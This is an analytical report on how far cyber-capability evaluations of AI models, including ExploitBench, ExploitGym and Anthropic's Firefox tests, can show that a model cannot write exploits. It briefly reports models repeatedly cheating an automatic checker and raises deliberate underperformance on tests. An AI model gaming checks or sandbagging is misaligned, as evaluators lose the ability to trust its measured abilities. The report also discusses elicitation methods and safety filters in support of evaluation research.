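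Jones and colleagues' main test on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues assumed that the attacker's queries would resemble the testers', and they tested only chat requests and multiple-choice questions.

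This method is hard to apply to exploits. It needs success rates above zero, so it can't be used when every attempt has failed. Measuring very low rates is also expensive. Jones and colleagues could mostly get them from the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, but for an exploit that takes hundreds of steps, testers have to repeat the whole run. An average Mythos Preview run on ExploitBench cost $204, so 100 runs on each of 100 bugs would cost about $2 million.

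Kazdan and colleagues forecast the share of tasks a model will solve if it gets more tries at each one. They assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to the number of successes on each task. They average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the curve, where p is a task's success rate on a single try, to predict the share of tasks solved within k tries. In their tests, this was more accurate than earlier methods.

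Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that such forecasts depend on the assumed curve. In general, the results of n tries per task don't determine the share of tasks solved in more than n tries, however many tasks the testers add. They used public data in which models made 10,000 tries at each problem. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, even perfect knowledge of the results of 16 tries per problem would only show that the share still unsolved after 1,000 tries was between 0.003 and 7.6 per cent. On a set of easier problems, the same model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 tries. At that rate, it would have a 98 per cent chance of failing all of 16 tries, but a 73 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000.

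Singh and Singh also give a limit that doesn't assume a curve. If a model fails all n tries on a share q of tasks, it will fail all k tries on a share of at least q^(k/n). Based on GPT-5.5's record on ExploitBench, q is 93 per cent or more, with 95 per cent confidence. With 30 tries per bug instead of three, the share it fails could therefore be as low as 48 per cent, so its 123 failures don't rule out that it could exploit half of such bugs.

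Cyber benchmarks often allow too few tries per task to improve on this. ExploitGym's main test gave each model one try per task, and *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) also reports single-try results.

### What a report of failures should state

Readers can calculate these limits if a report gives the number of tasks and the number of tries at each. A total such as "350 failed runs" isn't enough, because it could mean 350 tries at one bug or one try at each of 350 bugs. Lee and Brumley's best-of-three scoring is better suited than an average over runs to arguing that a model lacks an ability. The report should also explain how the testers chose the tasks, because a convenience sample may not support claims about similar bugs the way a random sample does.

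Testers should also report the budget, as *CyberGym-E2E* does with its limits of $10 and 90 minutes per run. They should say whether the model used its budget, since agents can give up early, including on ExploitBench, as *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) notes.

The report should give upper limits on the model's success rate, both for a single task and across tasks. For GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a suitable statement would be: "The model never achieved code execution in three runs of up to 300 turns on each of 41 V8 bugs. If these bugs are a fair sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would exploit no more than 7 per cent of similar bugs in three runs. On any single bug, its success rate per run could be as high as 63 per cent."

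## How far can a test understate what a model can do?

The upper limits in the last section apply to a model as the testers ran it. GPT-5.5 failed to achieve code execution in 123 runs on ExploitBench, but every run used the same tools, instructions and budgets. With a better set-up, its success rate might be higher than the calculated limit. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a test shows and what the same model can do with a better set-up. This gap adds to e, the chance that a test misses an ability the model has, and repeating the test under the same conditions doesn't remove the gap.

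Much of the gap between a model's test results and its actual ability can come from ordinary shortcomings in the test, such as a missing debugger or a time limit that ends a run too soon. A model might also deliberately underperform, and then better tools and longer runs may not reveal what it can do.

### Meta's benchmark and Google's tools

In April 2024 Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a benchmark that included tasks in finding and exploiting memory errors in small, artificially generated programs. No model did well. Meta's researchers concluded that language models "have a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt exploitation in their present state.

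Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, repeated two groups of these tests under different conditions. Meta had given each model a whole source file and required a single answer with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand's system, Project Naptime, let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The model could take up to 16 steps, and the system automatically checked whether its solution worked. Each model got up to 20 separate tries.

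The top score on the "buffer overflow" tests, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than it can hold, rose from 0.05 to the maximum of 1.00. On the "advanced memory corruption" tests, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. The second comparison understates the improvement because the 0.24 belonged to a different model. GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.76 with Naptime, had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper.

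Some of the gain also came from the extra tries. Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt 20 times, which makes it possible to separate the two effects for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test and set-up | Score after 1 try | Score after 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

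On the buffer overflow tests, the new set-up, Naptime, accounted for most of the improvement. On the memory corruption tests, one try with Naptime did no better than 20 tries without it, and GPT-4 Turbo needed both Naptime and 20 tries to reach a score of 0.55.

The memory corruption rows come from a corrected version of the tests. Many of the original programs contained an unintended and much easier way to cause a crash, which Glazunov and Brand removed. They also compiled the programs with a checker that reliably turns memory errors into crashes. The checker alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one try from 0.12 to 0.26, so Meta's scoring had probably missed some inputs that corrupted memory.

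The wording of the instructions also affected scores. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests didn't mention that the model had to exploit a memory error. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Without that sentence, the weakest models gained little. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 after 20 tries with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from a complicated set of tools. An evaluator who measured the elicitation gap on GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore have badly underestimated it for GPT-4 Turbo.

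Meta's researchers may still have been right that these models wouldn't disrupt exploitation. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, because the tests don't require finding the right place to look in a large system. But the low scores were poor evidence for Meta's conclusion, because GPT-4 Turbo could pass all the buffer overflow tests it had almost completely failed.

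### Coaching and harnesses on ExploitBench

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench in several set-ups to find out how much the harness matters. In the main set-up, every model used the same plain harness, which gave no help in managing the record of a long session. It cut the output of any command to 2,000 characters and stopped commands after 60 seconds.

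In the second set-up, the harness also guided the model with prompts. If the model went 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, the harness prompted it to submit what it had. When the model had used three quarters of its turns, the harness prompted it to concentrate on the most advanced capability still within reach. If the model stopped early, the harness prompted it to continue.

Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. They didn't test any other model in its developer's harness. The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

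| Model | Set-up | Engine primitives | Past the heap sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Coached | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coached | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Coached | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
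| Kimi K2.6 | Coached | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | Plain | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview | Coached | 37 | 27 | 16 |

The coaching messages contained no advice about V8 or exploitation, so GPT-5.5 succeeded on the additional bugs using skills it already had. Luck may explain part of the increase from 13 to 22, but Codex CLI produced a similar total of 20. If GPT-5.5 can build engine primitives for at least 22 of the bugs, the plain set-up missed at least 41 per cent of those, even with three tries at each.

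Gemini's fall from 16 to 8 is harder to interpret. With coaching, the number of bugs for which it reached the faulty code fell from 40 to 29, and about three times as many runs ended early because the connection to the model failed. At least part of the fall may therefore be unrelated to how Gemini responds to coaching. An evaluator with only the coached results would have credited it with half as many engine primitives as it had already achieved.

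GPT-5.5 achieved code execution with Codex CLI in a run that cost $17.80. It had nearly succeeded on the same bug in the plain set-up, where it gained control of what the program did next but didn't run its own code. With only three runs per set-up, the difference between zero successes and one could easily be luck. But Codex CLI also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10, so an attacker could make about five times as many attempts for the same money.

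Coaching helped Mythos Preview get past the heap sandbox on six more bugs but reduced its successes at code execution by two. No set-up was best at every stage. When arguing that a model can't do something, testers should therefore credit it with its best result at each stage, whichever set-up produced it.

A single success is enough to refute a claim of inability, so the scores of zero matter most. In the plain set-up, the eight public models scored zero 18 times across three measures: engine primitives, getting past the heap sandbox and code execution. Three of those zeros became successes in another set-up: Kimi obtained engine primitives, Opus 4.7 escaped the heap sandbox once and GPT-5.5 achieved code execution once. The additional runs gave the models more chances to get lucky, but an attacker would have those chances too.

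ExploitGym doesn't separate models from harnesses in this way. Wang and colleagues ran most models in their developers' own harnesses, but they ran Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. They gave every model the same instructions, but Mythos Preview also had a file of guidance. They acknowledge that one set of instructions may favour some models, and that specialised exploitation tools, which they didn't provide, might raise success rates. Some of the differences between models on ExploitGym may therefore be differences in elicitation.

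### More time and more tokens

Even with a good harness, a test can understate what a model can do if the time limit is too short. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 per cent of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24 per cent. Wang and colleagues then gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and gained almost nothing afterwards. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours and showed no clear sign of levelling off.

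The six-hour runs raised the number of tasks that at least one model had solved from 190 to 239. Some of the 49 additional tasks may have needed only another try, not more time. Because of the cost, Wang and colleagues didn't give GPT-5.5 six hours, although it had run out of time more often than Mythos. Its score of 120 may understate what it can do by more than Mythos's score does.

The result strengthens the case that Opus 4.6 lacks the ability. Its failures at six hours are better evidence than its failures at 30 minutes because they make it unlikely that a little more time would have helped. Better tools or instructions might still have helped.

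Other tests limit the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular published tests with much higher limits than evaluators typically set. They let the models compress the record of their earlier work so that long sessions would fit in the models' limited working memory. According to the institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 per cent of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical limit, whereas many earlier ones had soon stopped improving as the limit rose.

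A run at the limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The main expense comes from repeating long runs over many tasks. The institute warns that it made too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness.

A follow-up, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures the effect by the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because AISI had reported in May that the longest task in its suite took 12 hours, so the estimate may extend beyond anything the models attempted. No model completed a separate simulated network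 attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A token limit first makes a model fail the longest tasks it could otherwise complete. The institute found that a model needs more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. It stresses that individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, which it has tested only on cybersecurity and software engineering.

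A full exploit chain may take experts weeks or months. If the trend holds for tasks this long, a model could need billions of tokens, far more than the budgets in these tests. A billion tokens would cost up to about $1,200, based on the institute's highest cost per run. A developer might hesitate to spend that on every run of a large test, but it is far less than the $250,000 that Google paid for one escape from Chrome's process sandbox.

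The effect also differs between models and tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, found that newer models gained more from large budgets, but that the best way to use extra computing power depended on the benchmark. The institute's results suggest that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model writing an exploit can often do this by running the exploit to see whether it works. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

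Irregular proposes choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all tries divided by the number of successes. This cost tends to fall as longer runs begin to succeed, then rises as more of the budget goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for comparing models or estimating what attacks would cost. It may be too small for ruling out a capability, because a wealthy attacker who needs only one working chain can afford to keep going even when each additional success costs more.

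### Giving up, refusing and being blocked

A model can also fail with most of its time and tokens unused. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and made about a fifth as many model calls. Its records show that it often gave up on bugs it judged unexploitable. Opus 4.7 may also be weaker at exploitation, so stopping early may not explain the whole difference.

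Opus 4.7 can work for longer than it did on ExploitGym, where it averaged only 54 calls per task. ExploitBench instructed models not to give up, and in the runs where Opus 4.7 built an engine primitive, the first one took 161 turns on average. Testers can reduce this source of error by telling a model to persist and restarting runs that end early.

Refusals had a smaller effect. GPT-5.4 declined 36 ExploitGym tasks for safety reasons and GLM-5.1 declined 23. Wang and colleagues had arranged access without the companies' safety filters, but models also learn to refuse during training. GPT-5.4 solved about 6 per cent of the tasks it didn't refuse. If the refused tasks were about as hard as the others, it would have solved about two more than the 54 it did. Even if it had solved all 36, its total would have been 90, below GPT-5.5's 120. On a smaller test, or with a model that refused more often,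 refusals could account for most of the failures.

Safety filters made a much larger difference. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without OpenAI's default filters. When Wang and colleagues turned the filters back on and used standard instructions, the filters blocked every attempt by the model to write an exploit. In 88 per cent of cases, they stopped the model before it used any tools. In the rest, it made a few requests but got no further than examining the environment.

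A tester who used the ordinary public service could therefore have recorded zero successes for GPT-5.5, one of the two strongest models in the study. That result would have been evidence about the filters, which someone might bypass or remove, but almost none about the model's ability to exploit software. To test whether a model lacks this ability, evaluators need unfiltered access and should count refusals separately from failed exploits.

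### Cheap improvements and further training

An attacker can also improve a model before using it, or between attempts. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that hacking suits this because success is easy to recognise. If a program can check whether an attack worked, a model can try many approaches and learn from the results without an expert's help. The potential profits may also justify spending a lot on computing.

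Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a freely available model that is now old and far weaker than the leading ones. On CTF challenges from a competition for high-school students, its average success rate on one try was initially 58 per cent. With less than $36 of computing time, they raised that rate to above 81 per cent, a relative increase of more than 40 per cent.

The most effective method was to have the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions for the next one. This worked better than repeating the task with the same instructions. Tests that only repeat a task can therefore underestimate an attacker, even one who makes no more attempts than the testers. Allowing more rounds of interaction also helped, although the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same command.

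The 40 per cent increase combines the effects of better technique and more attempts, because the starting score allowed one try and the improved score counted success on any of several. The challenges were far easier than exploiting a browser. A more capable model might gain more from the same methods, as GPT-4 Turbo did from Naptime, or less if it already plans and corrects itself well.

Retrying also requires a target that the attacker can reset. If the attacker gets only one try, rewriting the instructions after a failure doesn't help, so they have to improve the model beforehand. For a full exploit chain, this mostly limits the final attack on the victim, because the exploit developer can reset their own copy of the browser and operating system as often as they like.

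Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts. After training on these five times, it did better on new challenges. Training on them ten times raised its first-try success rate on the training challenges but made its answers less varied, so extra tries helped less. Testers who fine-tune a model should therefore measure its success over many tries as well as on the first.

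Neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym fine-tuned any model, so neither shows how much training on worked exploits would help. This is a serious omission when arguing that a model cannot build full exploit chains, because Goemans and colleagues' strictest standard for elicitation includes fine-tuning. The result from training on 33 easy CTF solutions shows that a small amount of training can help, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much training would help a model exploit V8 or the kernel.

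One team is unlikely to think of every improvement. On CyberSecEval 2, Google's researchers found a twentyfold improvement with a model that Meta had already tested. Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators watch public leaderboards for better methods and let independent reviewers read the records of individual runs. Evaluators could also hold a contest with a prize for getting the highest score from a given model. If many well-funded teams failed to improve the score, a large hidden ability would be less likely, though further improvement might still be possible.

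### Model differences and set-up differences

Lee and Brumley argue that differences in set-up matter much less than differences between models. Moving GPT-5.5 to Codex CLI added code execution on one bug, whereas Mythos Preview achieved it on 18 in the plain set-up. They also report that the public models' runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, rather than clustering at the 300-turn limit. They conclude that reasoning limits these models more than budget does.

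The comparison with Mythos is a good reason not to attribute ExploitBench's ranking to the harness. Coaching and Codex CLI also helped GPT-5.5 obtain many more engine primitives, but it didn't get past the heap sandbox on more bugs. If the plain harness had been the main obstacle to getting past the sandbox, at least one of these changes should probably have helped more.

But an argument that rules out a capability depends on whether a particular model can succeed at all, however far behind Mythos it is. One more success, which would barely change a ranking, would disprove the claim that GPT-5.5 can't achieve code execution in V8 with the defences on.

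The pattern of stalls is weaker evidence than Lee and Brumley suggest. The limit didn't stop the runs that ended before reaching it, but the models may have given up too soon. Lee and Brumley added coaching because some models stopped early in the first experiments. GPT-5.5's improvement suggests that at least some of its earlier runs had ended, or gone wrong, when it could have achieved more.

Mythos succeeded within 300 turns, but a weaker model may be able to do the same work given more turns. Lee and Brumley found that models which reached a given stage took broadly similar numbers of turns on average, but these averages exclude any run that would have needed more than 300. They also claim that each step took about ten times as many turns as the one before, which, if true, would be a reason to expect a larger budget to matter.

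Their experiment limits how much of the models' failure the plain harness could explain. General encouragement didn't enable any of the eight public models to achieve code execution within 300 turns, and a commercial harness added only one bug to GPT-5.5's total. The experiment leaves open what these models could do with thousands of turns, specialised exploitation tools, fine-tuning, or notes carried over from earlier runs. Nobody has tested these changes together on either benchmark, and their effects might add up.

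Testers can narrow this uncertainty by improving one condition at a time until the results stop rising. Wei and colleagues recommend doing this for at least the number of tries and the number of rounds per try, and publishing evidence that performance has levelled off. Results that are still rising, as Mythos's were on ExploitGym, give only a lower bound on the model's ability. Results that have levelled off may still rise if testers improve a different condition.

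For a single V8 bug, the results suggest that e can be far above the 0.05 used in the earlier estimates. The plain set-up missed at least 41 per cent of the bugs for which GPT-5.5 could build engine primitives. If e were 0.41 and the other invented figures stayed the same, failure on one such bug would reduce the probability that a model can build a full exploit chain from 20 to 11 per cent, rather than to 2.6 per cent. Even a test with many bugs can miss an ability. GPT-5.5 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 bugs in either the plain or the coached set-up, but then did so on one of them with Codex CLI.

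## How long does a finding of inability stay true?

A test result describes how one version of a model, in one set-up, performed against one version of a program. The result stays true of that test, but people usually want to know whether the next model will fail too, or whether the same model will still fail after a year of use. Relying on the result can lead them to the wrong answer to either question. Anthropic's tests on Firefox in early 2026 are the best-documented case.

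### The Firefox test in March and April 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Anthropic then tested whether it could also exploit them. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how the model attacked a stand-alone, stripped-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which behaved like a renderer with no process sandbox. To succeed, the model had to read a secret file and copy its contents to another file, which code inside the engine shouldn't be able to do. The team ran the test about 350 times, varying the hints about which code to examine, and repeatedly tightened the automatic checker because the model kept finding ways to cheat it.

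Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in two cases, and five other Claude models produced none. In their report of 6 March, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude "isn't yet writing" full-chain exploits, but called the result "an important early warning sign". In a companion report, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), they put the cost of the runs at about $4,000. Models were much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, and they thought this gap was unlikely to last very long.

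On 7 April, 32 days later, Carlini and colleagues reported a rerun of the test with Claude Mythos Preview. The model produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of a processor register but did not get code to run. Their report doesn't give the number of attempts, but *Firefox 147*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, gives 250, five at each of 50 groups of crashes. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded 72.4 per cent of the time. The summary gives Opus 4.6 a rate of 0.8 per cent, or two successes in 250.

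Bad luck in March can't explain the difference, because Opus 4.6 succeeded in only two of 350 independent runs. The 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is therefore 1.8 per cent. Thousands more runs would have measured that rate more precisely, but Anthropic would have learned nothing from them about Mythos Preview.

The March statement was fair. It concerned the models of the time, and its authors expected them to improve. The finding did not extend to the next model. The statement about full chains was also an inference, because the test had no process sandbox for the model to escape. Opus 4.6 could barely manage one stage with the defences reduced, so a full chain seemed out of its reach. Nothing in the April report shows that this rule-out argument led to the wrong conclusion about Opus 4.6.

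Ben Asher and colleagues introduced the test in the companion report as a way to measure the upper limits of Claude's abilities, but in the technical report they said it had measured a "capability floor". The technical report is right, since two successes show the least that Opus 4.6 can do.

Public findings can also be out of date when they appear. Carlini and colleagues described their April results as the work of "the past month", so Anthropic was apparently testing Mythos Preview within days of publishing the March reports. Anyone outside the company who relied on those reports was relying on results from the previous model.

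### Did any chain reach the kernel?

The 181 exploits weren't full chains, because the rerun also left out the process sandbox and other defences. Carlini and colleagues' evidence for chains comes from separate work on complete browsers.

The exploit that combined four vulnerabilities escaped the renderer and the operating system's sandbox, and Carlini and colleagues say the model wrote one of this kind autonomously. But they don't claim that the four-vulnerability exploit gained control of the kernel, so by their description it was not a full exploit chain.

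People helped to build the attack that did reach the kernel. The model found the flaws and built the initial browser exploit by itself, and Anthropic's staff then "worked with" it on the later stages. Carlini and colleagues don't explain what the staff contributed or whether this attack was developed from the four-vulnerability exploit.

The model may not have needed much help joining exploits. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two, three or four flaws to take over a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. Those attacks began with access that a web page doesn't have, so they are only the last part of a chain.

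Outsiders have verified parts of this. For each browser exploit, Anthropic has published only a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file. If the company later releases the file, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the one from April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues concede, the hash doesn't prove what the file contains. They promised to publish the exploits within 135 days of reporting the flaws, and in July 2026 their report still contained only the hashes.

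Mozilla, which develops Firefox, has confirmed much of the bug-finding. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 to the model, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. A published sample of bugs found by AI models includes several that could let an attacker escape Firefox's process sandbox. Mozilla lets models search for these escapes on the assumption that the renderer is already compromised, and it generally doesn't build exploits to test whether a bug is usable. It has therefore confirmed that the model can find the bugs a chain needs, but not that anyone has combined them into one.

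ExploitBench also checked Mythos Preview's exploits against V8, in a test that ends with control of the renderer. The outside evidence for a large improvement at individual stages is therefore strong, but the evidence for the complete chain is still Anthropic's own account.

The April report also describes new failures. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them. It also failed to exploit a flaw it had found in software that runs virtual machines. These results are as informative about Mythos Preview as the March results were about Opus 4.6, but applying them to later models is just as risky.

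### Two other jumps

Anthropic's crash-severity test shows a similar pattern across a wider range of software. Models look for crashes in about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program accepts input. Carlini and colleagues grade the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, different from ExploitBench's, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

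Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times and tier 2 about 100 times, but produced only one tier-3 crash. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers, a little more than twice as many as either older model. It also reached tiers 3 and 4 a few times, and tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

Neither older model had reached tier 4, but the next major model, Mythos Preview, reached tier 5, so the two tiers above the older models' best result were not a reliable margin of safety. The older models' record of no tier-5 results in 7,000 runs was fairly precise, since it is consistent with a true rate of at most about three in 7,000, well below Mythos Preview's ten.

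OpenAI's models made a comparable jump on ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues counted one kernel success for GPT-5.4 and 22 for GPT-5.5. Successes on userspace programs and on V8 nearly doubled, so someone who expected kernel successes to grow at the same rate would have predicted about two.

Luck is also unlikely to explain the difference here, even with one attempt per task. GPT-5.4's one success in 193 tasks gives an upper limit of about 2.4 per cent on its success rate, compared with GPT-5.5's rate of 11.4 per cent. Even if all 36 tasks that GPT-5.4 refused were kernel tasks, its upper limit on the rest would be only 3 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these models' current unreliability as a "durable safety guarantee".

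### How steady gains produce a jump

An exploit usually depends on many steps, and failure at any of them can ruin it. If there are n independent steps and the model completes each with probability p, its chance of completing all of them is p^n. For ten steps:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

A model whose success rate at each step rises from 50 to 80 per cent becomes about a hundred times as likely to complete a ten-step task. Whatever the starting rate, a 1 per cent relative improvement at every step gives a relative improvement of about 10 per cent in the chance of completing the whole task.

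This arithmetic explains only part of why the Firefox improvement looks so sudden, because the improvement at each step was also large. If the task had ten equal, independent steps, the rise from 0.8 to 72.4 per cent would mean that the failure rate at each step fell from 38 to 3 per cent. With 100 such steps, it would have fallen from 4.7 to 0.3 per cent, an even larger proportional drop.

The size of the measured rise also depended on which bugs were in the test. According to *Section 3*, from the same third-party summary, almost every successful run used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent. Most of the 181 exploits were therefore repeated successes with two unusually exploitable bugs. That is enough for an attacker, who needs only one working exploit. But if the original set hadn't included those two bugs,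 Anthropic would have reported a rise from about zero to 4.4 per cent, and the two models would have seemed much closer in ability.

Direct measurements of a single step show the same gain in reliability. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models the patches for 18 Firefox bugs and 50 tries to trigger each bug. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven bugs, while Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8 each did so on only one.

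### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden improvements in language models well before models could write exploits. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when their scores rose sharply.

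Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. If a ten-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, its score follows the same p^n curve as a ten-step exploit. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. Testing with more questions also showed that some models that had seemed to score zero were occasionally right. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

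Wei, Tay and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact scoring can hide gradual progress, but whether it explains every case of apparently sudden improvement is still disputed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing, even under continuous scoring, until their general ability to predict text passed a threshold, so partial credit on those tasks would not have shown that improvement was coming.

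The rule-out argument depends more on whether evaluators can find a smooth curve in advance than on whether one exists. Schaeffer and colleagues could choose a better score after seeing which models succeeded, but an evaluator whose model fails has to guess which partial result leads to success. The all-or-nothing score is also the relevant one for harm, since an attacker gains little from an exploit that almost works. A capability can therefore improve smoothly by one measure and still surprise defenders.

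Evaluators can fine-tune a failing model to find out what it can do, and the results may also help them predict what later models will do. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained weaker models on examples of a task, and some that would otherwise have scored no better than chance began to succeed. The researchers used these results to predict, in some cases, when models trained with up to four times as much computing would succeed without fine-tuning. They used standard language and mathematics tests, and nobody has shown that the method works for exploits.

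### When partial scores give warning

Xiao and colleagues' tests let us compare an early milestone with full success. Besides the Firefox patches, the researchers gave models 21 Windows kernel patches without the source code. An exploit counted if it took over Firefox's JavaScript engine or gave an ordinary Windows user full system rights. They call the Windows exploits full chains, but these start with code already running on the machine.

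| Model | Firefox bugs triggered (of 18) | Firefox bugs exploited | Windows bugs triggered (of 21) | Windows bugs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

The two models scored similarly at triggering bugs but very differently at exploiting them. A high triggering score shows that a model has one of the abilities needed for exploitation, but not how soon it will have the rest. Anthropic had seen this before with Claude Opus 4.5, which came close to solving every task in CyberGym, a test of crash reproduction, in late 2025 but produced no exploits in the March test on Firefox.

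Milestones nearer the end are more informative. In several of the Windows trials, Opus 4.8 gained read and write access to kernel memory and learned where the kernel's code was, but failed to combine these into an exploit. An evaluator who saw only the score of zero out of 21 would not have known that the model lacked little more than the final step in those trials.

Partial scores would also have made the Firefox test a clearer warning of the April results. *Firefox 147* reports at least partial success in 4.4 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 15.2 per cent of Opus 4.6's. For Opus 4.6, that is 38 runs out of 250, of which only two were full successes. The March reports gave only the full successes.

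By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview's results without the two easy bugs are a warning about later models. It succeeded at least partially in 85.2 per cent of those runs and fully in 4.4 per cent.

Partial scores still don't predict when a model will achieve full success. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi notes that this later model had almost as many partial successes on the Firefox test as Claude Mythos 5, but its full success rate was only about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Low partial scores aren't always reassuring either, because the crash-severity test gave almost no sign that tier 5 was near. Evaluators therefore have good reason to retest soon when they see near misses, but less reason to wait when they see none.

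### How fast the trend is moving

Several groups have tried to measure how quickly models' hacking ability grows. They estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes at a given success rate. They then calculate how long the best models' time horizon takes to double.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The institute's November 2025 estimate was eight months, which is also the figure in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers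 find* reports that the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research, whose study involved ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

The table shows how much longer the tasks within reach of the best models become at each rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
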